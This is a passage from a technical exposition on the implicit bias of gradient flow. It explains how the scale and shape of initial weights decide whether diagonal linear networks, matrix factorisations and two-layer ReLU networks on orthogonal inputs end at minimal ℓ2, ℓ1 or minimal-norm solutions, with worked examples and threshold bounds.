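Suppose the only training point is x = (1, 2) with label 2. The interpolators are the solutions of β₁ + 2β₂ = 2. The one with least ℓ2 norm is (0.4, 0.8), and the one with least ℓ1 norm is (0, 1). Solving the formula above for several values of α gives the following endpoints.

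| α | β₁ | β₂ | ℓ1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 1.200 |
| 1 | 0.394 | 0.803 | 1.197 |
| 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.952 | 1.048 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.995 | 1.005 |

To see why, look at how fast a coefficient can change. Because w₊,i w₋,i always equals α²,

dβ_i/dt = 4(w₊,i² + w₋,i²) g_i = 4√(β_i² + 4α⁴) g_i.

If α² is large, the square root is about 2α² for every coefficient, and training is ordinary linear regression at a higher speed. If α² is small, a coefficient changes faster as it grows, so the gap widens between coefficients that grow early and the rest.

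In the example, the second input is twice as large as the first, so G₂ = 2G₁ throughout. For β₂ to grow from order α² to order one, its exponential factor must reach about 1/α². The factor for β₁ is then the square root of that, about 1/α, so β₁ reaches only about α, as in the last two rows.

The same reasoning gives the ℓ1 norm for any data. A coefficient can reach ordinary size only if 4|G_i| comes close to ln(1/α²). Dividing 4G by ln(1/α²) therefore gives a vector whose entries are ±1 where β_i is non-zero and between −1 and 1 elsewhere. This vector lies in the span of the inputs, which is the optimality condition for the least ℓ1 norm.

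*Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks under Infinitesimal Initialization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole path in this limit, extending a theorem by Pesme and Flammarion. Training stays on a long plateau until one coefficient reaches its threshold. The coefficients already active then quickly readjust to fit the data as closely as possible without changing sign, and another plateau begins. Each plateau lies near a saddle point of the loss, so the process is called saddle-to-saddle dynamics. To show the plateaus clearly in a four-coefficient model, Zhao and colleagues started from a scale of 10⁻⁶⁰ and used high-precision arithmetic.

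### Why the nearest weights are not the answer

In linear regression, gradient flow ends at the interpolator nearest to the starting weights. In a diagonal linear network, it does not generally minimise the distance between the weights w₊ and w₋ and their starting values. Woodworth and colleagues calculated the penalty that minimising this distance would imply. It has the same two limits as Q_α but is a different function in between.

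The difference is large when α is small. The squared distance from (α, α) to the nearest pair of weights that represents a positive coefficient β_i is about β_i − 2α√β_i. The nearest-weights penalty therefore approaches the ℓ1 norm with an error of order α, whereas the error for Q_α is of order 1/ln(1/α²). At α = 0.01, these are 0.01 and about 0.11. Gradient flow follows a curved path through weight space, and the distance between its endpoints does not determine where it stops.

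### Initialisation shape

The initial weights need not all be equal. Suppose both weights for input i start at αs_i, where the fixed positive numbers s_i describe the shape of the initialisation. The derivation goes through with α²s_i² in place of α², so the penalty becomes

Σ_i α²s_i² q(β_i/(α²s_i²)).

For large α this is close to Σβ_i²/(4α²s_i²), a weighted ℓ2 norm that penalises inputs less if their weights started larger. For small α, the coefficient of |β_i| is about ln(1/α²) − ln(s_i²). As α shrinks, the first term, which is the same for every input, grows without bound while the second stays fixed, so the shape changes the kernel limit but not the rich limit.

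In the example with x = (1, 2), starting the weights for the first input three times as large as those for the second moves the kernel limit from (0.4, 0.8) to about (1.38, 0.31), so the model relies mostly on the first input. The rich limit is still (0, 1). At α = 0.01 the endpoint is about (0.088, 0.956), compared with (0.010, 0.995) for equal starting weights, so the shape of the initialisation still has a visible effect at a scale that looks small.

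With two layers, the shape of the initialisation stops mattering as α shrinks because the weights grow exponentially. Starting a weight three times larger shortens the time it takes to become large by a fixed amount, while the total time grows like ln(1/α). With three layers, each weight grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other two, and the total time is of order 1/α. Starting all three weights of a coefficient three times larger then cuts this time by two thirds, however small α is.

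Zhao and colleagues prove that with three or more layers, the limit is a weighted ℓ1 norm, whose weights depend on the shape and can differ between positive and negative coefficients. The solution is still sparse, but it may use different inputs from the plain ℓ1 solution. In their example with four inputs and two training points, the plain ℓ1 solution uses the third and fourth inputs. Halving the penalty on the first coefficient gives a solution that uses the first and fourth.

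### When the two layers are unbalanced

Tying u_i and v_i together hides one more choice, the relative size of the two layers. Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues (2021), in *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape*, trained the layers separately, with β_i = u₊,i v₊,i − u₋,i v₋,i and both pairs starting at the same values (u_i, v_i). They found the same penalty as before, except that

(u_i² + v_i²)/2 takes the place of α².

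Initialisations with the same product size, |u_i v_i|, can produce different biases. If both weights start at 0.1, their product is 0.01 and training in the example ends at (0.097, 0.952). If they start at 10 and 0.001, the product is again 0.01, but the mean square of the weights is 50, and training ends at (0.400, 0.800), the ℓ2 solution to three decimals. In the second case the large weight barely moves, so the model is effectively linear in the small one.

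The claim that shape does not matter in the rich limit holds if the ratio between the layers stays fixed as the weights shrink. If the ratio grows at the same time, the outcome depends on which happens faster. Azulay and colleagues define s = (|v| − |u|)/(|v| + |u|), which is zero for balanced layers and approaches ±1 as one layer dominates. The ℓ1 limit requires |uv|/(1 − s²) to go to zero. In their simulations of sparse regression, very unequal layers gave high test error even when |uv| was tiny.

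Imbalance between layers affects ReLU networks differently from linear ones. In *Get rich quick*, Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) find that rapid feature learning requires balance in linear networks, but that larger output weights can speed it up in a ReLU network with one hidden layer. If the output weights of a linear network hardly move, training the input weights is just linear regression. In a ReLU network, the small input weights change direction quickly, which changes the data points on which each neuron is active. When Kunin and colleagues trained a wide ReLU network on labels from a narrow one, its neurons aligned with those of the narrow network if the initial weights were small and the output weights were larger than the input weights. The neurons did not align when the input weights were larger. This matches the asymmetric phase diagram of Luo and colleagues, where larger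 input weights push a network towards the linear regime.

The ℓ1 norm itself also depends on the architecture. In a fully connected linear network, β = Σ_j a_j w_j, and every hidden unit can point in any direction. The least total mass Σ_j |a_j||w_j| needed to represent β is then its ordinary length |β|. Azulay and colleagues proved that vanishing initial weights lead to the interpolator of least |β|, again assuming zero training error. For exactly balanced weights that initially represent a vector β₀, they found the penalty

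|β|^(3/2) − (3/2)|β₀|^(−1/2) β₀·β.

As β₀ shrinks, the second term goes to zero like the square root of |β₀|, leaving only the length of β. A kernel method could have the same bias as this limit, even though the tangent kernel changes during training, so a changing kernel does not by itself imply a preference for sparse solutions. In both architectures, as the initial weights shrink to zero, training selects the function that needs the smallest sum of squared weights.

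### Many hidden units per input

So far each input has had a fixed number of hidden units. Woodworth and colleagues also studied a wide parallel network, in which each input has m hidden units of its own:

β_i = Σ_j U_ij V_ij, with j running from 1 to m.

All the weights start as independent Gaussian numbers of size α, with no pairing to cancel the initial output. As in the ReLU network, the random signs leave each β_i with an initial size of about α²√m. It might seem that this is the number to compare with the labels, but the dynamics depend on a second quantity, half the sum of squares:

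S_i = ½ Σ_j (U_ij² + V_ij²).

Gradient flow is dU_ij/dt = g_i V_ij and dV_ij/dt = g_i U_ij. Differentiating β_i and S_i gives

dβ_i/dt = 2g_i S_i and dS_i/dt = 2g_i β_i.

These two equations depend on the weights of the m hidden units only through β_i and S_i. Like the total mass of a ReLU network, S_i is a sum of positive terms, so it starts close to α²m.

Let m grow while α²√m goes to zero and α²m approaches a fixed value c². In the limit β_i starts at zero, S_i starts at c², and the solution is

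β_i = c² sinh(2G_i) and S_i = c² cosh(2G_i).

This is the earlier formula with c² in place of 2α². Gradient flow therefore selects the interpolator that minimises Q_μ, with

μ² = α²m/2 = c²/2.

The initial output drops out because it is only a starting position, which training can easily correct. The bias depends on how readily each coefficient moves, and that is

dβ_i/dt = 2√(β_i² + c⁴) g_i.

If c² is much larger than the coefficients needed to fit the data, all the coefficients respond equally fast to the gradient, and training selects the solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm. If c² is much smaller, the coefficients that have already grown respond fastest.

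A network can therefore start with almost no output and still be in the kernel regime. With a million hidden units per input and α = 0.01, each coefficient starts at about 0.1, but c² is 100. More generally, if α is of order m^(−1/3), then as the network widens, the initial output tends to zero and c² grows without limit. Woodworth and colleagues point out that wide networks enter the kernel regime in this way without large outputs or paired neurons.

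Under the mean-field scaling, c stays fixed, and so does the penalty Q_μ. Widening the network removes the random fluctuations in the initial coefficients but does not bring the solution closer to the one with the least ℓ1 norm. In the example with x = (1, 2), the infinitely wide network ends at about (0.379, 0.811) for c = 1, which is close to the ℓ2 solution, and at about (0.069, 0.965) for c = 0.1. The network reaches the ℓ1 solution only in the limit where c goes to zero, which requires α to shrink faster than 1/√m.

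### From coefficients to matrices

Woodworth and colleagues state their theorem for a more general problem. The model is a d × d matrix M = UVᵀ, where U and V have m columns each. Each label is a weighted sum of the entries of M, and the weights form a measurement matrix. If all the measurement matrices are diagonal, only the diagonal of M affects the labels, and the model is the wide parallel network.

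The theorem also covers measurement matrices that commute. Symmetric matrices that commute are diagonal in a common basis, and Gaussian initial weights have the same distribution in every basis, so the same argument applies. The penalty Q_μ then acts on the spectrum of M. It approaches the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) for small μ and the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) for large μ. The theorem requires commuting measurements, the infinite-width limit described above, and convergence to zero training error.

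Matrix completion, the task of filling in a matrix from some of its entries, violates the first condition because its measurement matrices generally do not commute. Each has a 1 at the position of one observed entry and zeros elsewhere. The experiment by Woodworth and colleagues with 60 known entries of a 10 × 10 matrix therefore tests whether the rule extends beyond the theorem. They made the rank-one target by multiplying two random Gaussian vectors.

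The switch near α²m = 1, described in the previous section, was somewhat sharper at larger widths. The boundary followed α²m as the width varied, which supports c rather than the initial output as the relevant scale.

Tu, Aranguri and Jacot (2024), in *Mixed Dynamics In Linear Networks*, later explained much of this without assuming that measurements commute. For Gaussian initial weights and a width much larger than d, they proved that each singular value s of M changes at a rate approximately proportional to

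√(s² + α⁴m²),

which is the factor √(β_i² + c⁴) from the parallel network. A single network can therefore be lazy along some directions and rich along others. Singular values below α²m change at a common rate, as in a kernel method, while those that grow past it accelerate.

The boundary also depends on the task. According to Tu and colleagues, it lies where α²m is comparable to the target's largest singular value, so the rule that c of order one marks the boundary applies only when that singular value is itself of order one. In the matrix completion experiment, the target's only non-zero singular value was about 10, which would put the boundary nearer α²m = 10 than 1.

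Tu and colleagues' formula describes how M moves, but it does not identify a norm that training minimises. *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017) conjectured that vanishing initial weights always lead to the solution with the least nuclear norm, and proved it for commuting measurements. The matrix completion experiment is consistent with this conjecture but also with a preference for low rank, because the target had both low rank and the least nuclear norm. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) separated the two explanations by reducing the number of known entries in 100 × 100 matrices. With too few known entries, training no longer found the solution with the least nuclear norm.

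*Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) then gave a counterexample with a 4 × 4 matrix. Its known entries allow a rank-two completion with nuclear norm 400, but gradient flow from vanishingly small initial weights reaches a rank-one completion with nuclear norm 20,002.

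## ReLU networks on orthogonal inputs

For diagonal linear networks, the penalty that gradient flow minimises is known exactly at every initial scale. No comparable formula exists for ReLU networks, so proofs have to follow the whole path of training. In 2022, Boursier and colleagues did this for networks with one hidden layer and orthogonal inputs. They proved that training leads to a minimal-norm interpolator as the initial weights shrink to zero, and they knew of no earlier result of this kind for regression with a non-linear network.

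### The theorem

The network, the squared loss and gradient flow are those of the first section. The theorem assumes the following:

- The inputs x_1, …, x_n are orthonormal, which requires d ≥ n.
- No label is zero, and the sum of y_i² over the positive labels differs from the sum over the negative ones.
- The start is balanced, with Gaussian input weights of size α and random signs for the output weights.
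- At least one neuron with a positive output weight starts active on every positively labelled input, and at least one neuron with a negative output weight starts active on every negatively labelled input.

Under these conditions there is a threshold α* > 0, depending on the data and the width, such that gradient flow almost surely converges to a network with zero training loss if α ≤ α*. As α goes to zero, the limits of these flows converge to a minimal-norm interpolator. The limit in time has to be taken before the limit in α, because at any fixed time a small enough α leaves the network close to zero.

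The condition on the labels excludes only exact ties, while the one on the neurons is much more demanding. Two neurons can satisfy it if they start in the right directions, but with random directions the width must be exponential in n to make this likely.

### How one neuron moves

Orthogonality simplifies the motion of each neuron. Taking the inner product of dw_j/dt = a_j D_j with x_k removes every term except the one for x_k itself:

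d(w_j·x_k)/dt = a_j (y_k − h(x_k))/n if w_j·x_k > 0, and 0 if w_j·x_k < 0.

The component of w_j along x_k therefore responds only to the error on x_k. Once the neuron is inactive on x_k, that component stops changing. Training can thus remove points from a neuron's activation pattern, the set of training points on which it is non-zero, but cannot add them.

This makes the last assumption necessary as well as sufficient for reaching minimal norm. In a minimal-norm interpolator, all non-zero positive neurons point in one direction and are active on every positively labelled input. A neuron that starts inactive on one of those inputs can never reach that direction. *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (2023) contrasts this with orthogonally separable data, where inputs with the same label have positive inner products. There, moving a neuron towards one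 input also moves it towards the others with the same label, so it can become active on inputs where it started inactive.

Early in training, the output is close to zero and the error on x_k is close to y_k. If a positive neuron is active on a negatively labelled input, its component along that input falls until it reaches zero. Boursier and colleagues showed that the flow has a solution for all time only if the derivative of the ReLU at zero is set to zero. With any other value, the component would have to keep falling when it reached zero, but it cannot move below zero, so the equation has no solution past that point. Town and colleagues point out that PyTorch also sets this derivative to zero.

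Soon after training starts, positive neurons are active only on positively labelled inputs and negative neurons only on negatively labelled ones. From then on, the two sets train as separate networks.

### Neurons turn while they are small

Write w_j = e^(ρ_j) u_j, where u_j has length one, and let s_j = ±1 be the sign of a_j. Balance gives a_j = s_j e^(ρ_j). Splitting dw_j/dt = a_j D_j into its parts along u_j and perpendicular to it gives the equations in polar form:

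dρ_j/dt = s_j D_j·u_j and du_j/dt = s_j (D_j − (D_j·u_j) u_j).

The neuron's length appears in neither equation and matters only through the errors inside D_j. These hardly change while the whole network is small, so a neuron of length 10⁻²⁰ turns as fast as one of length 10⁻². The smaller neuron takes much longer to grow to ordinary size, because ρ_j has to rise from about ln α to about zero at a speed of at most |D_j|. If α is small enough, neurons finish turning long before any of them is large. This first phase is early alignment, which Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly described in 2018.

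Early alignment does not require orthogonal inputs. *Early alignment in two-layer networks training is a two-edged sword* (2024) proves a general version and gives a three-point dataset on which alignment prevents training from reaching zero loss. For networks with more than one hidden layer, *Compressive Sensing* (2026) describes the question as widely open.

With orthonormal inputs, the directions are explicit. Let

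D₊ = (1/n) Σ y_k x_k over positive labels, and D₋ = (1/n) Σ y_k x_k over negative labels.

A positive neuron that starts active on every positively labelled input turns towards D₊, and a negative neuron that starts active on every negatively labelled input turns towards −D₋. Each remaining neuron turns towards a partial sum that leaves out the inputs on which that neuron is inactive.

For a neuron in the first group, let z be the cosine of its angle with D₊. Once it has become inactive on the negatively labelled inputs,

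dz/dt ≈ |D₊|(1 − z²), so z ≈ tanh(|D₊|(t + t₀))

for some constant t₀. The gap 1 − z shrinks like e^(−2|D₊|t). Suppose that |D₊| is larger than |D₋|, as Boursier and colleagues do; the other case is its mirror image. After a time ε ln(1/α)/|D₊|, where ε is a small constant, the gap is of order α^(2ε). In the same time no neuron can grow by more than a factor of about α^(−ε), so all of them are still no larger than about α^(1−ε).

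### Aligned neurons grow without turning

Let M be the total mass of the neurons aligned with D₊, which for balanced neurons is Σ|w_j|². Their combined output on a positively labelled input is

M (D₊·x_k)/|D₊| = M y_k/(n|D₊|).

At every moment, the group therefore fits the same fraction, M/(n|D₊|), of each positive label. The remaining errors stay proportional to the labels, so D_j shrinks but keeps the direction of D₊. The neurons already point in that direction, so they do not turn.

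Substituting the shortened D_j into the equation for ρ_j gives

dM/dt ≈ 2|D₊| (1 − M/(n|D₊|)) M.

This is the logistic equation, the standard model of growth towards a ceiling. At first M grows exponentially at the rate 2|D₊|. It levels off at n|D₊|, which equals √(Σ y_k²) over the positive labels, the mass that the minimal-norm formula assigns to them. Since M starts at order α², it reaches ordinary size after a time of about

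ln(1/α²)/(2|D₊|) = ln(1/α)/|D₊|.

The rise itself is short by comparison. Going from 10 to 90 per cent of the final mass takes about 2.2/|D₊|, whatever α is.

If the inputs were not orthogonal, the output on x_k would also depend on the inner products of x_k with the other inputs. The group would then fit some labels sooner than others, D_j would change direction, and the neurons would turn while growing. Unequal lengths have a similar effect, although Boursier and colleagues describe unit length as a convenience. If the inputs are orthogonal but differ in length, neurons first align with Σ y_k x_k, but a single neuron that fits the labels must point along Σ y_k x_k/|x_k|². A group that fits several points then has to turn somewhat as it grows.

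Alignment is never exact, and small deviations can accumulate over a time of order ln(1/α). Much of the proof bounds these deviations. The proof must also show that positive neurons outside the group are still small when the group has fitted the positive labels. These neurons grow more slowly because their partial sums are shorter than D₊.

### The second plateau

The neurons aligned with −D₋ have also been growing since the start, but at the lower rate |D₋|, so they reach ordinary size only after a time of about ln(1/α)/|D₋|. Until then the network is almost stationary, because the first group has almost no error left to correct and the second is too small to affect the output.

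The network is then close to a saddle point of the loss, where the gradient is zero but the loss still decreases in some directions. Adding a negative neuron of length r along −D₋ reduces the loss by about |D₋|r², which is tiny for small r, so leaving the saddle takes a long time. Boursier and colleagues proved that the weights stay within a small power of α of one fixed saddle for nearly the whole interval between the two times. The second group then follows its own logistic equation up to mass n|D₋|, while the first group barely moves.

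Town and colleagues later described the limit of the whole path when time is measured in units of ln(1/α). This limit is a step function that jumps between saddle points. Under the neuron condition of the 2022 theorem, there are only two jumps, at times 1/|D₊| and 1/|D₋|, and neither affects the other.

The four orthonormal points from the first section, with labels 3, 4, −5 and −12, illustrate the order of events. They give |D₊| = 5/4 and |D₋| = 13/4, so the negative group grows first. For α = 10⁻⁶, ln(1/α) is about 13.8, and the leading-order formulas give the following.

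| Time | State of the network | Loss | Total mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to about 4 | Neurons turn and grow but remain small | 24.25 | near 0 |
| about 4.3 | Negative group fits −5 and −12 | falls to 3.125 | rises to 13 |
| about 5 to 10 | Second plateau | 3.125 | 13 |
| about 11 | Positive group fits 3 and 4 | falls towards 0 | rises to 18 |

The final mass of 18 is the minimum found earlier. Training reaches it here by building one complete neuron direction at a time, each with the least mass that can fit its labels.

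### The final approach

After the second rise, the network is close to a minimal-norm interpolator, but its loss is not yet zero. To show that training converges nearby, Boursier and colleagues use an inequality of the form

|∇L|² ≥ κL with κ > 0,

known as a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality. Under gradient flow dL/dt = −|∇L|², so wherever the inequality holds, the loss falls at least as fast as e^(−κt). It cannot hold along the whole path, because at a saddle the gradient is zero and the loss is not. In this last phase the network satisfies

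|∇L|² ≥ 2L · min(M₊, M₋)/n,

where M₊ and M₋ are the masses of the two groups. Near the endpoint the right-hand side is about 2|D₋|L, and the proof uses the slightly weaker constant κ = |D₋|. For the last step, Boursier and colleagues rely on a general convergence theorem by Chatterjee. That theorem strictly requires a smoother loss than a ReLU network has. They say that adapting it is straightforward, but leave out the details.

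The proof also shows that the endpoints approach one particular minimal-norm interpolator as α shrinks. Minimal norm fixes the direction and total mass of each group but not how that mass is divided among its neurons. During early alignment, the neurons' directions follow almost the same path for every small α. Once aligned, all the neurons in a group grow by nearly the same factor. The random starting weights therefore determine each neuron's share of the mass, which does not depend on α in the limit.

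In this setting, training does not need small initial weights to fit the data, though the initial scale affects which interpolator it reaches. Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025), in *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data*, proved that about log n neurons are enough to reach zero loss with high probability at any initial scale, if the inputs are orthogonal or nearly so and each |a_j| starts at least as large as |w_j|. For orthogonal inputs, they found that the final exponential rate lies between order 1/n and order 1/√n, and they conjecture that it is nearly always of order 1/√n, the faster of the two. Boursier and colleagues' rate agrees with this conjecture, since |D₋| is 1/√(2n) when the labels are ±1, half of each sign.

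### A two-point example

Boursier and colleagues illustrated the theorem with the two-point data from the first section. With the bias coordinate, the inputs are

x_1 = (−0.5, 1) with label −1, and x_2 = (2, 1) with label 1.

The inner product is −1 + 1 = 0, so the inputs are perpendicular. Their lengths differ, but each group of neurons has only one point to fit, so neither group has to change direction as it grows. The network had m = 60 neurons and started from α = 10⁻⁶/√m, or about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. About a quarter of the neurons have a positive output weight and start active on x_2, and about a quarter have a negative output weight and start active on x_1, so the neuron condition is almost certain to hold.

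With n = 2,

D₊ = (2, 1)/2, so |D₊| = √5/2 ≈ 1.118, and
D₋ = −(−0.5, 1)/2, so |D₋| = √1.25/2 ≈ 0.559.

The ratio |D₊|/|D₋| is exactly 2, so the second escape should come about twice as late as the first. In the experiment, the loss stayed near its starting value for about 5,000 iterations of gradient descent, and the network left the second plateau around iteration 11,000. The ratio of the two escape times is therefore about 2.2, close to the prediction.

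The iteration counts agree less well than their ratio. At the stated step size of 0.001, the formula ln(1/α)/|D| gives about 14,000 and 28,000 iterations. A different constant in front of the loss would change both counts by the same factor, so the ratio is the more reliable comparison.

The functions learned along the way can be worked out by hand. The positive neurons align with (2, 1), so as functions of the position x they are multiples of σ(2x + 1), with a kink at −0.5. That is the position of the other data point, because being perpendicular to x_1 means being zero there. On the second plateau the network computes

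h(x) = 0.2 σ(2x + 1),

which is 1 at x = 2 and 0 at x = −0.5. The loss has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25. The negative neurons then add −0.8 σ(1 − x/2), whose kink is at x = 2, and the loss goes to zero. The final curve is the minimal-norm fit from the first section, with a mass of about 0.45 in one group and 0.89 in the other.

A straight line fits these two points, but training did not find it. This contradicts a conjecture in some earlier work that training finds a linear fit whenever one exists.

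### The threshold scale

The theorem guarantees that α* exists, but the paper omits its exact value. Boursier and colleagues say that, roughly, one can infer from the proof that

α* is of order e^(−Θ(n))/√m,

where Θ(n) stands for a quantity that grows in proportion to n. In terms of the width-adjusted scale c = α√m, the threshold is e^(−Θ(n)), with no further dependence on the width.

The factor 1/√m arises in the early alignment phase. The errors must stay close to the labels while the neurons turn, so the network's output must stay well below the smallest label. The proof bounds the output by the total mass, which starts at about mdα² because each w_j has d entries of size α, so α must be much smaller than 1/√(md). Boursier and colleagues note that this resembles the mean-field scaling. Here d must be at least n, but √d is negligible compared with an exponential in n. The exponential factor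 comes from the later phases, in which groups of neurons with similar growth rates have to separate.

Even below the threshold, the proof gives only a weak bound on the distance to minimal norm. The final weights are within about α^(ε/240) of the limit, where ε is again a small constant that depends on the data. If ε is 0.1, this bound is about 0.9 even for α = 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The theorem therefore describes the limit as α → 0, but experiments are needed to find how close a network gets at a realistic α.

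### Experiments with larger weights

At scales above the threshold but still in the mean-field regime, Boursier and colleagues observed that training also seems to approach a minimal-norm interpolator, but without stopping at an intermediate saddle. The escape times suggest why. The plateau at the saddle lasts about ln(1/α)(1/|D₋| − 1/|D₊|), while each rise takes a few multiples of 1/|D₊| or 1/|D₋| regardless of α, so the two rises overlap when ln(1/α) is only a few units.

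Much larger initial weights change the endpoint of training. In another experiment, a network with 60 neurons fitted five points on a line, which cannot all be perpendicular, starting from either c = 10⁻⁴ or c = 10. With the small start, the neurons gathered into a few directions, training passed an intermediate saddle, and the fitted curve had few kinks. With c = 10, the neurons barely moved, and the curve was close to the fit of the tangent kernel at initialisation. With two input coordinates, the total mass at c = 10 is about 2c² = 200 before training. The large start reached zero loss much faster because it passed no saddles. Boursier and colleagues report similar results from large weights on orthogonal data and from unbalanced starts.

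Town and colleagues trained networks on 32 orthonormal points with random Gaussian labels, using either a tiny balanced initialisation, in which each neuron's input vector has length 10⁻³⁰/√m, or PyTorch's default, which draws input weights between ±1/√d and output weights between ±1/√m. As the width increased, the sum of squared weights after training approached the theoretical minimum with the tiny initialisation but kept rising with the default. The minimum for such labels is typically about 16. The default weights have a sum of squares of about m/3 before training, or 333 for 1,000 neurons, and lazy training leaves most of the excess in place.

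Boursier and colleagues also tried inputs that were only roughly orthogonal, using 75 random Gaussian points in 150 dimensions with labels from a six-neuron network. They trained 200 neurons from an initialisation scale of α = 10⁻²⁰/√(md). Their analysis extends to inner products of order α, but two random directions in 150 dimensions typically have a far larger inner product, about 0.08. The neurons again aligned with two main directions, and training passed an intermediate saddle around iteration 75,000. Late in training, the neurons moved slightly away from those directions. Two principal components accounted for about 80 per cent of the variance in the final input weights, so the result was close to a two-neuron network but not equal to one.

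They say the choice of 10⁻²⁰ confirms that the required scale is exponentially small in n, but one run with a single value of n cannot test that dependence. They also write that the tiny scale was needed only to make the saddle clearly visible, and that much larger weights led to similar final states. In these experiments, α affected the order in which the groups fit their labels more than it affected the final network.

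## Why the initial weights may have to be exponentially small

For orthogonal inputs, the threshold that Boursier and colleagues give for the initial weights shrinks exponentially with the number of training points, yet their networks ended in similar states when they started from much larger weights. Such thresholds are so small partly because of how small weights grow and partly because of loose steps in the proofs. An example with two weights is enough to show the effect of growth.

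### Two weights growing at different rates

Suppose two weights start at α and grow at constant rates s₁ > s₂:

dw₁/dt = s₁w₁ and dw₂/dt = s₂w₂.

The faster weight reaches one at time T = ln(1/α)/s₁. At that moment the slower weight is

w₂(T) = α exp(s₂T) = α^δ, where δ = 1 − s₂/s₁

is the relative gap between the rates. Suppose the data are fitted once w₁ reaches one, and the solution of least norm has w₂ = 0. Keeping w₂ below a tolerance ε then requires

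α ≤ ε^(1/δ).

If the slower rate is half the faster one and ε = 0.01, α = 10⁻⁴ is small enough. If the slower rate is only 5 per cent lower, δ is 0.05 and α must be at most 10⁻⁴⁰. This is below the smallest normal single-precision number, about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸. In a diagonal linear network of depth two, a coefficient is the square of a weight, so keeping the coefficient itself below 0.01 requires α to be at most 10⁻²⁰.

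Exponentially small initial weights do not make training exponentially slow. The time T is about 92/s₁ for α = 10⁻⁴⁰, only ten times as long as for α = 10⁻⁴.

If the gap δ shrinks as the training set grows, the upper bound on α can become exponentially small in n. For example, δ = 1/n gives α ≤ εⁿ = e^(−n ln(1/ε)).

In regression, the weights stop growing once the network fits the labels, but in classification they keep growing. Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020) found in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* that some limiting behaviour appears only when the training loss is far below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

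### The effect of depth

In a diagonal linear network of depth D, each coefficient is a difference of Dth powers, w₊^D − w₋^D. The gradient for a weight is then proportional to w^(D−1), so the two weights follow dw/dt = s w^(D−1). For D > 2 the solution is

w^(−(D−2)) = α^(−(D−2)) − (D−2)st.

When the faster weight reaches one, the slower weight satisfies

w₂^(−(D−2)) = δα^(−(D−2)) + 1 − δ, so w₂ ≈ α δ^(−1/(D−2)).

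The slower weight is now proportional to α, and the gap δ affects only the constant of proportionality. For D = 3, the slower weight is about α/δ, so the condition is α ≤ εδ. With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01 as before, the results are as follows.

| Depth | Largest α | Time for the faster weight to reach one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 92/s₁ |
| 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | about 2,000/s₁ |
| 4 | 2 × 10⁻³ | about 100,000/s₁ |

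The relative growth rate of a weight, (dw/dt)/w, is s w^(D−2). At depth two this rate is constant, so a small lead builds up slowly. In deeper models the rate increases with the weight, so the faster weight stays close to α for most of the time, then grows rapidly while the slower one is still small. Deeper models therefore take much longer to show any substantial growth.

Woodworth and colleagues derived the penalty that training minimises at every depth D ≥ 3. If all the weights start equal, this penalty has the same limits as at depth two. They report that α has to be only polynomially small to approximate the ℓ1 limit, even at depth three. At that depth, though, the ℓ1 solution is generally no longer the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. That fit minimises Σ|β_i|^(2/3).

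### Dimension and tolerance at depth two

For depth two, Woodworth and colleagues proved an explicit sufficient condition. Let B be the smallest ℓ1 norm of any interpolator. Gradient flow ends at an interpolator whose ℓ1 norm is at most (1 + ε)B if α is no larger than either of

(2(1 + ε)B)^(−(2+ε)/(2ε)) and exp(−d/(εB)).

With d = 10,000 inputs, a tolerance of ε = 0.1 and B = 1, the second expression is about 10^(−43,429). The large-α limit is far easier to approach: if the minimum ℓ2 norm is one, α = 6.8 is enough to bring the squared ℓ2 norm within 10 per cent of its minimum.

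The d in the exponent comes from a loose step in the proof. For small α, the penalty Q_α is approximately the ℓ1 norm times ln(1/α²), plus a correction of |β_i|(ln|β_i| − 1) for each coordinate. The proof bounds each correction below by −1, so the total correction is at least −d. But a correction equals −1 only when |β_i| = 1, and 10,000 coordinates cannot all have absolute value 1 if their absolute values sum to one.

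A tighter bound follows from the entropy of the coefficients. Let p_i = |β_i|/‖β‖₁ be the share of coordinate i in the ℓ1 norm, and let H = −Σ p_i ln p_i. This entropy is zero if one coordinate has the whole norm and ln d if all have equal shares. In these terms,

Q_α(β) ≈ ‖β‖₁ (ln(‖β‖₁/α²) − 1 − H).

The part of the correction that depends on how β is spread is therefore at most ln d per unit of norm, about 9.2 in the example.

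Training ends at a β whose penalty is no larger than that of the ℓ1 solution. In the worst case, the entropy is ln d for β and zero for the ℓ1 solution. With L = ln(B/α²), this gives

‖β‖₁/B ≤ (L − 1)/(L − 1 − ln d),

provided the denominator is positive. The ratio is at most 1 + ε if

α ≤ √(B/e) · d^(−(1 + 1/ε)/2).

The approximation to Q_α is off by at most 2α² per coordinate, which is negligible at these scales. So α needs to be only polynomially small in d, but exponentially small in 1/ε. In the example, the condition is α ≤ 6 × 10⁻²³, which is still tiny but far larger than 10^(−43,429).

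Woodworth and colleagues also proved a bound in the other direction. They compared two vectors of length one, the first with a single non-zero coordinate and the second with all coordinates equal to 1/√d. If Q_α were proportional to the ℓ1 norm, its ratio to that norm would be the same for both. They showed that the two ratios differ by a factor of at least 1 + ε whenever

α ≥ d^(−1/4 − 1/(8ε)),

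for d above a modest minimum. With the same d and ε, this rules out any α above 10⁻⁶. The entropy formula puts the actual crossing at about 6 × 10⁻¹², so this bound is loose as well. It also concerns the penalty alone. They take it as an indication that some regression problems need such a small α, without constructing one.

### A single training point that needs tiny weights

It is easy to construct such a problem. Take one training point with label 1, whose first coordinate is 1 and whose other 10,000 coordinates are all 0.9. The interpolator with least ℓ1 norm is (1, 0, …, 0), so B = 1. From the formula β = 2α² sinh(Xᵀν), where ν is now a single number, the endpoint is

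β₁ ≈ α²e^ν and β_i ≈ α²e^(0.9ν) for every other i.

This is the earlier comparison with δ = 0.1, except that 10,000 coefficients grow at the slower rate.

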